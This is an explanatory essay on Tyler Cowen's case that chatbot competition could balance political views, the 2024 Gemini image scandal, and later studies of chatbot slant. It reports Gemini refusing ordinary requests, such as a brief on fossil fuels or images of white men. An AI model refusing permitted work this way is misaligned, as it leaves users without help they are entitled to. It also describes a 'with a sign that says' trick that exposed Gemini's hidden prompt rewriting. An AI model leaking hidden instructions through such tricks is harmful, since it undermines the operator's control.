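# Tyler Cowen on political bias in AI models and the 2024 Google Gemini controversy

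## Cowen's 2023 case that chatbots could improve political balance

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who often writes about artificial intelligence. He holds a chair in economics at George Mason University, is faculty director of its Mercatus Center and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, according to the author's note in his *Is AI a Bubble?* (2025). In a May 2023 Bloomberg column, he argued that chatbots might give people a more balanced view of politics than cable television and Twitter did, because people could choose among many chatbots and ask any of them for the other side. Critics were already complaining that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, leaned left. These complaints intensified in February 2024 over images from Google's chatbot Gemini, and researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on whether choice among chatbots helps.

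### How a chatbot comes to lean

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text to reply to requests in writing. A political slant is a tendency to favour one political side in those replies, whether a stated test measures it or users perceive it. A slant can arise during two stages of training or through two kinds of intervention that need no training.

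Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The resulting base model picks up the patterns of its source text, including how often writers treat a given political view as normal or strange, so it can become biased without anyone at the company intending it. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who ran some of the first political tests on ChatGPT, thought this stage was the most likely source of the bias. In a post that UnHerd quoted in December 2022, he pointed to an "expected overrepresentation of establishment sources of information" in text from the internet.

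Fine-tuning is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), people wrote suitable answers to sample prompts for ChatGPT and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst, and OpenAI refined the model toward their preferences. If those people or their guidelines treat one side's arguments as more acceptable, the model's answers will shift toward that side. Rozado later compared many models and found that the larger political differences appeared only after fine-tuning, according to *How Chatbots became Political*.

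Fine-tuning can also be cheap. Rozado fine-tuned a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family into RightWingGPT, a chatbot with the opposite leanings to ChatGPT's. According to Rozado's description, reproduced in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, the training set held 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 489 longer answers on political topics. In *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado put the cost at about $300. So a few hundred examples could outweigh any political leaning from pretraining. That is worrying for people who distrust the few companies that fine-tune the popular chatbots, though it is also encouraging for those who hope rivals will fill the gaps.

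The other two routes work on a finished model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that accompanies the user's request. Adding one line, such as an instruction to stay neutral on abortion, changes every later conversation. In prompt rewriting, software alters the user's request before it reaches the model that produces the output, so someone who typed "write a speech on immigration" may get the answer to "write a respectful speech on immigration that avoids stereotypes". Users normally don't see the system prompt or the rewritten request. This kind of slant can appear overnight, and the company can remove it just as quickly.

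### What the early tests found

Most people who tested ChatGPT in its first months concluded that it leaned left. Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them rated its answers left-leaning. A January 2023 preprint by researchers in Munich and Hamburg reported a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Twitter users shared a cruder example, in which ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. Baum and Villasenor (2023) reported both findings in *The politics of AI*, a Brookings Institution commentary, and confirmed the poem result themselves in mid-April.

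Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "shortcomings around bias" in February 2023. By June, according to The American Mind (2023), ChatGPT would write warmly about Trump and present both sides of almost any controversy.

A more elaborate academic study came out that summer, after Cowen's column. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) used the 62 questions of the Political Compass, which places people on an economic left-right axis and a social libertarian-authoritarian one. Each question has four possible answers, from strongly disagree (0) to strongly agree (3), with no neutral option. The researchers collected the model's default answers, given without a request for a particular viewpoint, and then its answers while impersonating an average Democrat and an average Republican. Because an LLM's output varies from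 run to run, they repeated the questionnaire 100 times, with the questions in random order. They then resampled each set of 100 answers 1,000 times (bootstrapping) to get a steadier average for each question and role.

The comparison is a simple regression across the 62 questions:

Default_i = β0 + β1 × Political_i + ε_i

Here Default_i is the average default answer to question i, Political_i is the average answer in a partisan role, and ε_i is the error. The standardised β1 is the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for perfect opposition and 0 for no linear relation.

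The default answers correlated 0.96 with the Democrat's and −0.12 with the Republican's. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the default answers were unrelated to the average Republican's. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.86) only when the model played a radical Republican. On 62 politically neutral questions, both partisan roles gave answers close to the default, as expected if the method measures political views and not a quirk of the party labels. In British and Brazilian versions, the default matched a Labour supporter (0.98) and a supporter of the left-wing politician Lula (0.97). Motoki and colleagues could not tell whether the slant came from the training data or the algorithm, and thought it was probably both.

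Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use, though they concede in a footnote that it also tested text-davinci-002, which ChatGPT used in its first few months. They put the same 62 questions to ChatGPT. With GPT-4, it declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly. With GPT-3.5, the free version, it declined 33 and answered 24. When they forced a multiple-choice answer, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time.

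Motoki and colleagues had used an even more restrictive prompt. They told the model to list only its own choice, the average Democrat's and the average Republican's for every question, and it never refused. Hardly anyone talks to a chatbot that way. Narayanan and Kapoor also relayed Colin Fraser's finding that when the prompt named the two parties in reverse order, the model's "own" answers matched the Republican's most of the time.

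Fraser's result is more damaging than the refusals, because a real political leaning should not depend on which party the prompt mentions first. The refusals suggest that the study measured something users rarely saw. The other tests from that period partly share these weaknesses, since political quizzes tend to be multiple choice. The poem was at least an ordinary request, but it was one example, and it was out of date by June. ChatGPT probably did lean left in early 2023 when someone made it choose, but nobody outside OpenAI could know how much of that lean appeared in normal conversation.

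### Cowen's first reactions

Cowen had seen Rozado's first results and was fairly unconcerned about them. On Marginal Revolution, in *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), he called the chatbot "pro-Western" and "controversy minimizing", attributed its caution partly to commercial motives, and wrote that he would not have built it so differently. He added that any bias might lie in the training data rather than in its creators. He expected disputes over the subject, because every possible answer to a question such as whether Israel is an apartheid state angers somebody. If ChatGPT skirted a question, he suggested asking it for a speech or a dialogue in someone else's voice. UnHerd quoted him that month as judging ChatGPT "considerably more objective than most humans".

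Much of Cowen's optimism came from how fast AI was spreading. On 13 December 2022 he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that five years earlier he would have expected a highly concentrated industry, but that AI "spreads and democratizes very, very quickly". He still thought a few countries would dominate it, with the United States far ahead, which worried him.

By February 2023, Cowen was responding to conservatives who were upset that ChatGPT would not produce the points they wanted to read. In *LLMs and censorship* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, he told them to look at the models coming from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Baidu, and at the many services that could be built on them. Bots imitating Cowen already existed, and someone could commission a Jordan Peterson bot for a small sum. He compared the moment to the arrival of radio, when the best hope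 was that the medium would work and stay fairly unregulated, whatever one thought of the hosts on the first channel. If OpenAI had to refuse to write a poem praising Trump in order to survive, that was fine with him. On this view, a company's tuning of its model is a business decision that does limited harm as long as other companies can decide differently.

A month later, Cowen applied similar reasoning to state censorship. In the Marginal Revolution post *Yes, the Chinese Great Firewall will be collapsing* (2023), he wrote that the best models were so useful that Chinese users would seek them out, and that censorship would become even harder once a good model could fit on a phone.

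### The argument of the May 2023 column

Cowen posted a long excerpt of the Bloomberg column on Marginal Revolution, under the title *Might AI possibly boost social trust?*. It opens by conceding that people will use LLMs to create propaganda. He had described a similar use in a December 2022 post on the same blog, *How will ChatGPT affect American government?*, where he expected interest groups to flood regulators and Congress with machine-written comments and letters. But Cowen argued that LLMs also give readers a way to filter propaganda, and that once users learn how the models work, they can get "the degree of objectivity that they desire".

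Cowen then predicted that within a year or two there would be a variety of LLMs, some of them open source (anyone can download and modify them), and that people would use them to get the kinds of answers they want. He anticipated the objection that Americans could already choose between polarized outlets, such as Fox News and MSNBC, and that a choice of polarized chatbots might be no better.

Cowen argues that LLMs work on a "pull" basis: they respond to what the user asks, whereas a cable channel sends out a program that the viewer can take or leave. Even someone with a right-wing LLM can ask it for a left-wing or centrist perspective, and vice versa. He compares this to giving a Fox viewer a remote control with a button that brings up an opposing view within seconds. An LLM will also produce a debate or a compare-and-contrast answer on almost any issue.

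Cowen also argued that many left-wingers avoid Fox, or a conservative neighbour, because they find the personalities offensive or obnoxious. An LLM can give them the same view in a dry, analytical form without the personality, and they may be more willing to hear it.

Cowen wrote that there was "no knowing how much balance people will want" and that any prediction "should be quite hedged". He was also comparing chatbots with a particular cable channel or a fixed Twitter feed, which is not a high bar.

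For example, someone might ask a left-leaning chatbot whether their city should cap rents. The default answer might open with the families whom rising rents push out, describe caps as one way to keep neighbourhoods stable, and mention near the end that some economists worry about supply. Every statement would be true, but a hurried reader would come away in favour of caps. If the person then asked for the best case an economist who opposes caps would make, the chatbot could explain that owners may sell their flats or skimp on repairs, that builders may go elsewhere, and that the savings go to whoever already holds a lease, rich or poor. Asking for the two cases side by side would show that the dispute is largely about how much less gets built when rents cannot rise. These follow-ups take two sentences of typing, whereas a cable news viewer would have to rely on another channel covering rent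 caps that evening.

### What the argument depends on

Cowen's argument depends on three premises, though he did not list them. First, chatbots must differ from one another, so that one company's slant does not reach everyone. Second, they must present another viewpoint well when asked, since a weak version of the opposing case would leave readers more confident in their existing view. Third, users must want balance enough to ask for it.

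In 2023, chatbots seemed likely to offer a variety of political views. That March, Fortune (2023) covered a report that Elon Musk was planning a "based" rival to "woke" AI, the critics' label for systems they think favour progressive views by design. Narayanan and Kapoor were less sure of this variety, and worried about a small number of developers setting policies for billions of people. Schneier on Security's *AI to Aid Democracy* proposed a remedy quite unlike Cowen's, a "public option" AI that would act as a check on the companies.

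There was decent evidence that chatbots would argue a side on request, some of it from the research on bias. Motoki and colleagues' study depended on the model answering as a Republican when told to. They cited a 2023 paper in which Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, the co-author of Marginal Revolution, recommended this kind of prompt, such as asking how Milton Friedman might explain the causes of inflation. Narayanan and Kapoor called chatbots "highly steerable" and suggested that a user who disliked the default might only need a standing instruction to answer as a Republican or as a Democrat.

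The impersonations may not all have been accurate. When the model played a member of the military, a group that leans Republican, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican. The Trump poem shows that when a company's tuning rules out a request altogether, asking again does not help and the user needs a different chatbot. Access to other chatbots can make up for one that refuses a request, but users have less need of alternatives if one model will argue any side.

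Neither helps people who aren't interested in opposing views. Jonathan Greenblatt, the head of the Anti-Defamation League, warned in the Fortune article that a fragmented AI universe, like fragmented social media or network news, would be "bad for all users". He is right if people pick the chatbot that agrees with them and never ask it for anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same risk in their own suggestion, since an instruction that lets a Republican avoid a left-leaning default may also reinforce that person's existing beliefs. Fox viewers can already switch to MSNBC, but Cowen argued that an LLM makes the switch quicker and the other side less grating. He left open whether that would be enough.

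*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes at length a later version of this hope from Dan Williams, who argues that LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion". That could happen through default answers alone, without users having to ask for anything, but a great deal would then depend on whoever sets the defaults.

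## The Gemini image controversy of February 2024 and Cowen's argument

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chatbot formerly called Bard. Users could ask for pictures of almost anything, including people. About three weeks later, the feature's handling of race became a scandal.

On Wednesday 21 February, an account on X called End Wokeness posted Gemini pictures that showed the American founding fathers, Vikings and the pope as nonwhite. Liz Wolfe (2024) wrote in Reason the next day that it was barely an exaggeration to say the chatbot had "erased white people from human history". Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War got figures who were Black and often female, according to Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024). Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, noted that Gemini seemed to refuse every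 request for a picture of white men.

That Wednesday, Google's communications team replied on X that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On Thursday morning the company stopped Gemini from making any images of people. Morris (2024) reported the pause for Fortune within hours, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. By then the New York Post had put the story on its cover, and House Republicans had reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Google apologised and explained itself on Friday 23 February.

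With the pictures gone, critics turned to Gemini's writing. Thompson complained in Stratechery that the text was just as absurd, since Gemini would not help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or even help sell a goldfish. He quoted the election analyst Nate Silver, who had reproduced one bad answer on 25 February and wanted Google to shut Gemini down. The Economist reported that when someone asked whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm than Hitler, Gemini replied that it was "difficult to say". Econlib's *AI Bots Parrot Dominant Opinions and Biases* repeated this example.

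Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4% when markets opened on Monday 26 February. They were down nearly 6% by Wednesday and 8% a week after the first drop, according to Infonomena's *Google's Woke A.I. Fiasco Exposes Deeper Infowarp*. Kahn (2024) reported in *What Google's 'woke' AI image controversy says about AI* that some critics wanted the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign. Pichai called the failure "completely unacceptable" in a memo that week and said teams were "working around the clock" on it.

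### How the pictures went wrong

Google had built Gemini's image feature on a separate model, Imagen 2. Gemini turned each user's request into a prompt, and Imagen 2 generated the images that the prompt described.

Image models tend to draw the most common version of whatever someone asks for. If 80% of the pictures labelled "doctor" in the training data show white men, a model that always favours the most typical doctor will draw a white man nearly every time, so its pictures will be less varied than the data. John Herrman wrote in a New York magazine article, quoted by Platformer, that typing only "woman" into Midjourney, an early image generator, tended to produce a pouting, slightly sexualised white person.

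Companies can correct this by training on more varied pictures, but those cost money. Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of them for its Firefly generator. Prompt rewriting is much cheaper, because software only has to add a few words about ethnicity or sex. OpenAI had already done this with DALL-E 3, the image model in ChatGPT. Prompt rewriting also makes commercial sense, because the company doesn't know who is asking or what they have in mind, and a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits.

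Some users found a way to read the added words. They asked for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says", and left the sentence unfinished. Gemini's additions then appeared on the sign, which read "black african". This worked because the image model received the user's words and the additions as a single piece of text, with nothing to mark who had written which part.

Rewriting requests this way does no harm when someone asks for a picture of a person walking a dog, but it produces a false image when they ask for a German soldier in 1939. The software therefore has to distinguish requests that leave race open from those that settle it, either explicitly or through the historical setting, and Gemini's was very bad at this.

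In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account of the failure and named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan agreed that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image.

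The post does not mention prompt rewriting, though "tuning" could mean that, fine-tuning, or both. Platformer, writing the day before, had attributed both the wrong pictures and the refusals to rewriting, but rewriting explains the pictures better. Adding words to a prompt changes the picture, whereas a refusal means that the chatbot never sent a prompt on. The second fault Raghavan described explains the refusals only in part. A model that had just become too cautious about race should have refused requests for any race, but users complained about its reluctance to draw white people.

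### What Google admitted and what critics inferred

Google admitted that it had deliberately tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures, that the feature it released got obvious cases wrong, and that some results were "embarrassing and wrong". It denied that it had meant Gemini to produce inaccurate historical pictures or to refuse to depict any particular group.

Several critics did not believe the denial. Quillette held that Google had "deliberately engineered" the fault. Baker (2024), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, argued that the results were not errors. Thompson was a little more generous. He thought that, at best, Google was timid and willing to distort information to escape criticism, which he called shameful.

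These critics conflate two decisions. Someone at Google chose to make pictures of people more diverse, as Raghavan's post says. It is much harder to believe that anyone chose to depict racially diverse Nazis, because those pictures offended people of every political persuasion and Google withdrew them a day after they spread. Dave Willner, who had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a more mundane explanation. He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people at Google probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had.

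Still, the duller explanation doesn't clear Google of political slant, because a slant can get into a product without anyone planning it. A few minutes of typing in the names of historical figures would have exposed the problem. Either nobody tried this before the launch, or the people who did couldn't stop it. Companies test for the mistakes they worry about, and Google had evidently worried a lot about pictures with too few Black people and very little about pictures with too few white people.

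### Could users have got what they asked for?

Cowen's column was nine months old when the scandal broke, so applying it to Gemini is an inference he might not agree with. Marginal Revolution's posts from the last three days of February do not discuss Gemini, although Alphabet's shares were falling at the time. The closest is *Daniel Gross on the printing press and GPT* (2024), which quotes Thompson's interview with the investors Gross and Nat Friedman. Gross describes an LLM as a kind of "anti-book". He says books spread ideas and persuaded people of them, whereas an LLM sums up an ideology so bluntly that people notice what they had been going along with. It "takes away all the subtlety", and people react. The quoted passage does not name Gemini, and the post recommends the interview without adding an argument.

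Gross's idea fits the pictures. A newspaper can lean for years through its choice of stories without most readers being able to say how, but anyone can see what is wrong with a picture of a Black Nazi. His idea also differs from Cowen's, because Cowen expected people to get balance by asking for it, while Gross describes people noticing a slant they never asked about.

Cowen's comparison to a remote control does not fit Gemini's image generator, because users could not get the pictures they wanted by asking. Gemini refused when a user asked for a white man, and when a user asked for a medieval king, it produced a picture of something else. The second failure is worse in principle, because people who get a refusal at least know that they need to look elsewhere.

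The complaints about Gemini's text got less attention than the pictures, but they are more damaging to Cowen's argument. He was mostly interested in political argument, and few people form their views on issues like immigration from pictures. An environmentalist who wanted to hear the other side would ask for a case for fossil fuels, and if a chatbot will not write one, Cowen's method fails where he needed it to work. Users did overcome some text refusals by arguing politely with Gemini, but someone who is only mildly curious about the other side will not keep arguing with a chatbot.

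Cowen finds the answer about Musk and Hitler less troubling. The default answer was ridiculous, but Gemini did answer, and a user could then have asked for the strongest reasons to think Hitler was worse. After a refusal or a secret edit, the user has to turn to rival products.

Users could easily find alternatives to Gemini. Midjourney and ChatGPT both made pictures, and Stability AI previewed a new version of Stable Diffusion in the same week. Google had also just released Gemma, a pair of open models that outside developers could build on. By early March, an enthusiastic post on Marginal Revolution suggested that people in 2019 would have taken Claude 3 Opus, a new model from Anthropic, for artificial general intelligence. Cowen's earlier reasoning about ChatGPT and the Trump poem implies that Gemini's pictures did little harm, because people could generate images with other tools.

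That reasoning is weaker if the rivals lean the same way. DALL-E 3 also rewrote prompts to add diversity, though without causing a scandal on this scale. A few months later, a Marginal Revolution post about films that explore nonviolence included a passing complaint that LLMs "in general" suggest "politically sanctimonious movies". Switching chatbots would not have helped, because the complaint was about all of them. The writer thought of better films instead, which is harder for a reader who doesn't know any.

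Some of the alternatives were also much worse than Gemini. Platformer pointed to Gab, a right-wing platform that had launched 91 chatbots in a month, with instructions to deny the Holocaust and call climate change a scam. It warned that people who find mainstream chatbots too restrictive will go to products like these. It preferred looser restrictions and chatbots that learn what each user wants. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a memory for that purpose, while Gemini's users could not set a lasting preference about whom it drew. Memory would give people more control over the pictures they get, but in politics it could do the opposite of what Cowen hoped, because a chatbot that remembers its user's views can flatter them without being asked.

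### Market discipline or embarrassment

The conservative columnist Ross Douthat came closest to Cowen's position at the time. His New York Times column of 24 February, *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (Douthat, 2024), begins with an imaginary science-fiction story from 1956 about a "Truth Engine", a computer that guides people to the answer to any question. Douthat then describes a worried and a relaxed reaction to Gemini. The worried reaction, in The San Juan Daily Star's version of the column, is that Google was unusually blatant this time and that a subtler bias in the same direction runs through the whole internet. The relaxed reaction is that no single Truth Engine exists, that people would abandon Google's search engine if it gave results like Gemini's, and that they were already mocking Gemini all over a rival platform, Musk's X.

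Events bore out the relaxed view about the pictures, but that view applies much less well to subtle bias, because people don't abandon a search engine over a slant they can't see. A user who asks for a street scene in 1950s Ohio may not know whether the software has altered the request. A columnist in The Japan Times (2024) welcomed the fiasco for roughly this reason, writing that Google's investors were entitled to be furious but that the episode was "a blessing" for everybody else, because the laughable pictures drew more attention to questions of opacity and trust that deserved it.

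Public ridicule was the first thing that moved Google to act. Google paused the feature on 22 February, one day after the pictures spread on X and four days before its shares dropped, so the drop cannot have prompted the pause. A day is also too short for many customers to have left. The feature had been running for weeks, and users' private opinions of it had not led Google to withdraw it.

Competition probably made the ridicule more damaging to Google. City Journal took the episode as a case of Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which newer firms displace established ones that fail to adapt. People were starting to use AI answers in place of ordinary searches, so Google had to reinvent itself or fall behind. But the same pressure had led Google to rush out a half-baked product. If Willner was right that the staff lacked time, competition helped cause the failure as well as correct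 it.

The fall in Google's share price is hard to interpret. Investors may have feared that users would reject a slanted chatbot, or they may have concluded that Google was too disorganised to keep up in AI, regardless of any political bias in its images. Only the first reaction would be the kind of market discipline that Cowen's argument depends on.

Politicians were another source of pressure, and Platformer expected the matter to come up at a hearing in Congress. In Reason's June 2024 issue, Elizabeth Nolan Brown joked that the idea of politicians treating it with nuance might be Gemini's "least accurate representation yet". City Journal argued more directly against involving them, saying that a market can punish a company that forces pictures of female NFL players on its users, while a government is liable to make that approach the default for everyone. Cowen seems to have held a similar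 view of government control in general. In a Bloomberg column about small countries with one very large firm, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in early March, he wrote that government attempts to manage a major AI company "would probably not work".

None of these pressures pushes a company toward balance. Good Tech Things, a technology newsletter, expressed concern that critics on all sides would turn Gemini into "a shapeless pudding" that avoided giving a definite answer about anything. Refusing is the safest course for a company that fears another embarrassing screenshot, but it leaves the users Cowen describes with nothing to draw out of the model. Google's first remedy was a refusal of this kind. After 22 February, Gemini would no longer draw people at all, whether the request was for a Black Viking, a white Viking or someone walking a dog.

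## Whether competition has corrected political slant, 2024 to 2026

Ridicule made Google withdraw pictures that were obviously wrong, but slant in written answers is harder to notice. Competition can deal with that slant in the way Cowen described only if chatbots differ from one another, they present other viewpoints well on request, and users want to hear them. Nearly all the evidence on these conditions is newer than Cowen's 2023 column, so any conclusion drawn from it about his argument is an inference.

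### Whether chatbots differ

Just before the Gemini scandal, users had little political variety to choose from among AI models. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Elon Musk's Grok. He picked the models for variety and ran each test ten times per model in December 2023 and January 2024. Most tests placed most models left of centre, and only the Nolan Test rated the majority as centrist. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, where negative scores are left-wing, the models averaged −3.69 with a standard deviation of 1.74, which put the neutral score of zero more than two standard deviations from the average.

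These were quizzes again, and Rozado's prompts pressed the models to pick one of the permitted answers. GPT-4 still gave no usable answer 33% of the time, mostly because its replies stated that it had no political preferences. When Rozado left out the instruction to choose and changed some settings, the average share of unusable answers rose from 11% to 20%, but the political results barely changed. The pressure to choose is therefore less likely to have created the slant, though the tests don't show how often an ordinary user would have encountered the slant.

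Rozado also tested five base models and found no clear lean. This might suggest that slant enters during fine-tuning, but he called this part of the study inconclusive. The base models gave unusable answers 42% of the time, and when he checked a sample by hand, he agreed with his software's reading of their answers only 56% of the time. Where slant enters matters for Cowen's argument, because a rival can cheaply fine-tune its model differently, while companies that pretrain on the internet all start with much the same text.

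Some evidence suggests that the training text matters too. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an account of a study by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured the regime, compared with answers in English. An American company seems unlikely to have chosen that pattern, and a user who switched to another model trained on the same state-controlled press would probably find it there too.

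By 2026, however, the leading chatbots differed widely. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab. He used the models' programming interfaces, with no personalisation, and told them to write no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. As a check, the Post asked every question five times and had another AI model sort the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed about the same.

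OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model gave purely left-leaning answers almost as often. Google's model gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary of the test, identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and the Google model as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

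Anthropic objected that hardly anyone uses Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. This is a fair objection to the overall level of slant measured, since a model limited to 30 words may leave out a side it would otherwise include. But the word limit cannot explain the gap between the companies, because Gemini usually presented both sides under the same limit.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings and that it works to "measure and reduce political bias". OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own studies, which Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes as "purporting to show" that their models have no ideological bias. A company's figure and the Post's can differ widely and both be right, because they may count different things. The Post counted one-sided answers to a short list of contested questions. A company that counted slanted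 answers among all its chatbot's conversations would get a tiny share, even if every political answer leaned the same way, because most conversations are about something else. The Post's figure is more useful to someone who is about to ask a political question.

Its scoring is also limited because it rewards presenting two sides whether or not both deserve a hearing. Gemini gave both sides on whether the United States should use its military to seize new territory for resources. The other models offered no argument for conquest, and many readers would not count that against them. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about".

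Cowen's first condition has therefore been partly met. In June 2026, Gemini, the symbol of "woke AI" two years earlier, gave balanced answers by default. Users could not get a reliably conservative default, even from the companies that advertised one.

### What Musk's retuning did to Grok

Musk promoted Grok as "truth-seeking", criticised it for "parroting legacy media" and repeatedly tried to change its politics. In July 2025, users noticed that its answers had moved to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, Musk's AI company, had given Grok new internal instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased. Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

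The New York Times measured the change by asking Grok questions from an ideology survey over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about the government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, where Musk presumably did not want Grok to become more progressive.

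These figures show the direction of movement, but answers can move far to the right and still be left of centre, as many of Grok's were a year later. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning ones even more often. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya offered left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests Grok learned from the same data as the other chatbots, or even from their outputs.

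That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with RightWingGPT, which Rozado made by fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Perhaps xAI and Gab never tried anything so thorough. A line in a system prompt instructing a model to distrust the media doesn't specify how it should answer questions about abortion, whereas fine-tuning on hundreds of political answers gives it examples on each subject.

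Retuning Grok also caused problems worse than inconsistency. Free Systems blames hasty changes at xAI for Grok's "MechaHitler" persona. The Decoder attributes Grok's racist and antisemitic statements to deliberate neglect of safety guidelines, combined with prompting by X users. Either way, the owner's effort to offer a different political outlook made Grok more erratic and did not produce a dependable conservative chatbot.

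Few competitors followed Musk. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots, five mainstream and two overtly political, and concludes that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. According to Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke*, Meta did advertise its Llama 4 model as less biased than its predecessors and willing to answer more divisive questions, using Grok as the standard of comparison. But Americans who rated the main companies' models around that time judged those from xAI, which makes Grok, to be among the most left-leaning.

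### Whether chatbots give balance on request

Those ratings come from a 2025 study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, on which the Post based its test. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the researchers put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies. They collected written answers because they wanted something closer to ordinary use than a political quiz. The subjects included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. More than 10,000 people in the United States then rated the slant of the answers.

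For 18 of the 30 questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats also perceived one in those of seven. Raters perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

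The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Without that instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had produced a case for abolishing the death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. With it, a Google model's answer included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. Raters found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality for many of the models.

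This is encouraging for Cowen, because users can type an extra instruction themselves. But it is weaker evidence of how well a chatbot argues the other side's case. An answer can seem balanced to most raters while giving a weak version of one side's case that only someone who holds that view or knows the subject would notice. The ratings measure perception, and Hall acknowledges that answers users see as neutral may not be factually correct.

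Perception may also help explain why DeepSeek's results differ so much between the two studies. Its models seemed neutral to the public in 2025, but a reporter sorting 30-word answers a year later placed its model close to OpenAI's. The newer version may have leaned further left, or the tighter word limit may have removed qualifications that had made its longer answers seem fair.

### Whether users want it

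In the Stanford study, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party, Hall told the Post. They trusted the neutral answers more and said they were more likely to consider using the model that produced them. This goes against the fear that people will pick the chatbot that agrees with them, as many viewers did with cable news.

However, the researchers wrote the instruction to give a balanced answer, and the raters only judged the result. It is also easier to say that one prefers a balanced answer than to ask for one after the chatbot has said something agreeable. Neither the Stanford study nor the Post's test measured how often people do this in private conversations, which is the number that would matter most to Cowen's argument.

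OpenAI and Google were at opposite ends in 2025 and again in 2026. If people's stated preferences drove the market, OpenAI should have been under pressure to copy Google. Hall told the Post, "I would have thought the other models had caught up." A likely reason is that people rarely choose a chatbot for its politics. A March 2026 survey by Westwood's laboratory found that few Americans use AI directly to help them understand politics, although nearly half occasionally use it for news. Someone who picked ChatGPT to write emails or fix code is unlikely to switch because of its answers about the electoral college, and may never see them.

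Default answers affect those occasional news readers most, because they are not looking for a political argument and so have no reason to ask for a different answer. Budak points out that even people who never discuss politics with a chatbot read AI-written text, online and elsewhere. Cowen's remote control doesn't help them, because someone else prompted the AI.

Companies can also satisfy users by giving each of them a different answer. The Post quotes Sam Altman saying in 2023 that OpenAI would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was personalisation, because people mean different things by "neutral". Hall sees some appeal in separate models for different political views, because nobody would then feel that one company was dictating values to everyone. He also asks whether it is good if a chatbot chosen for its values "only tells you things you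 already believe".

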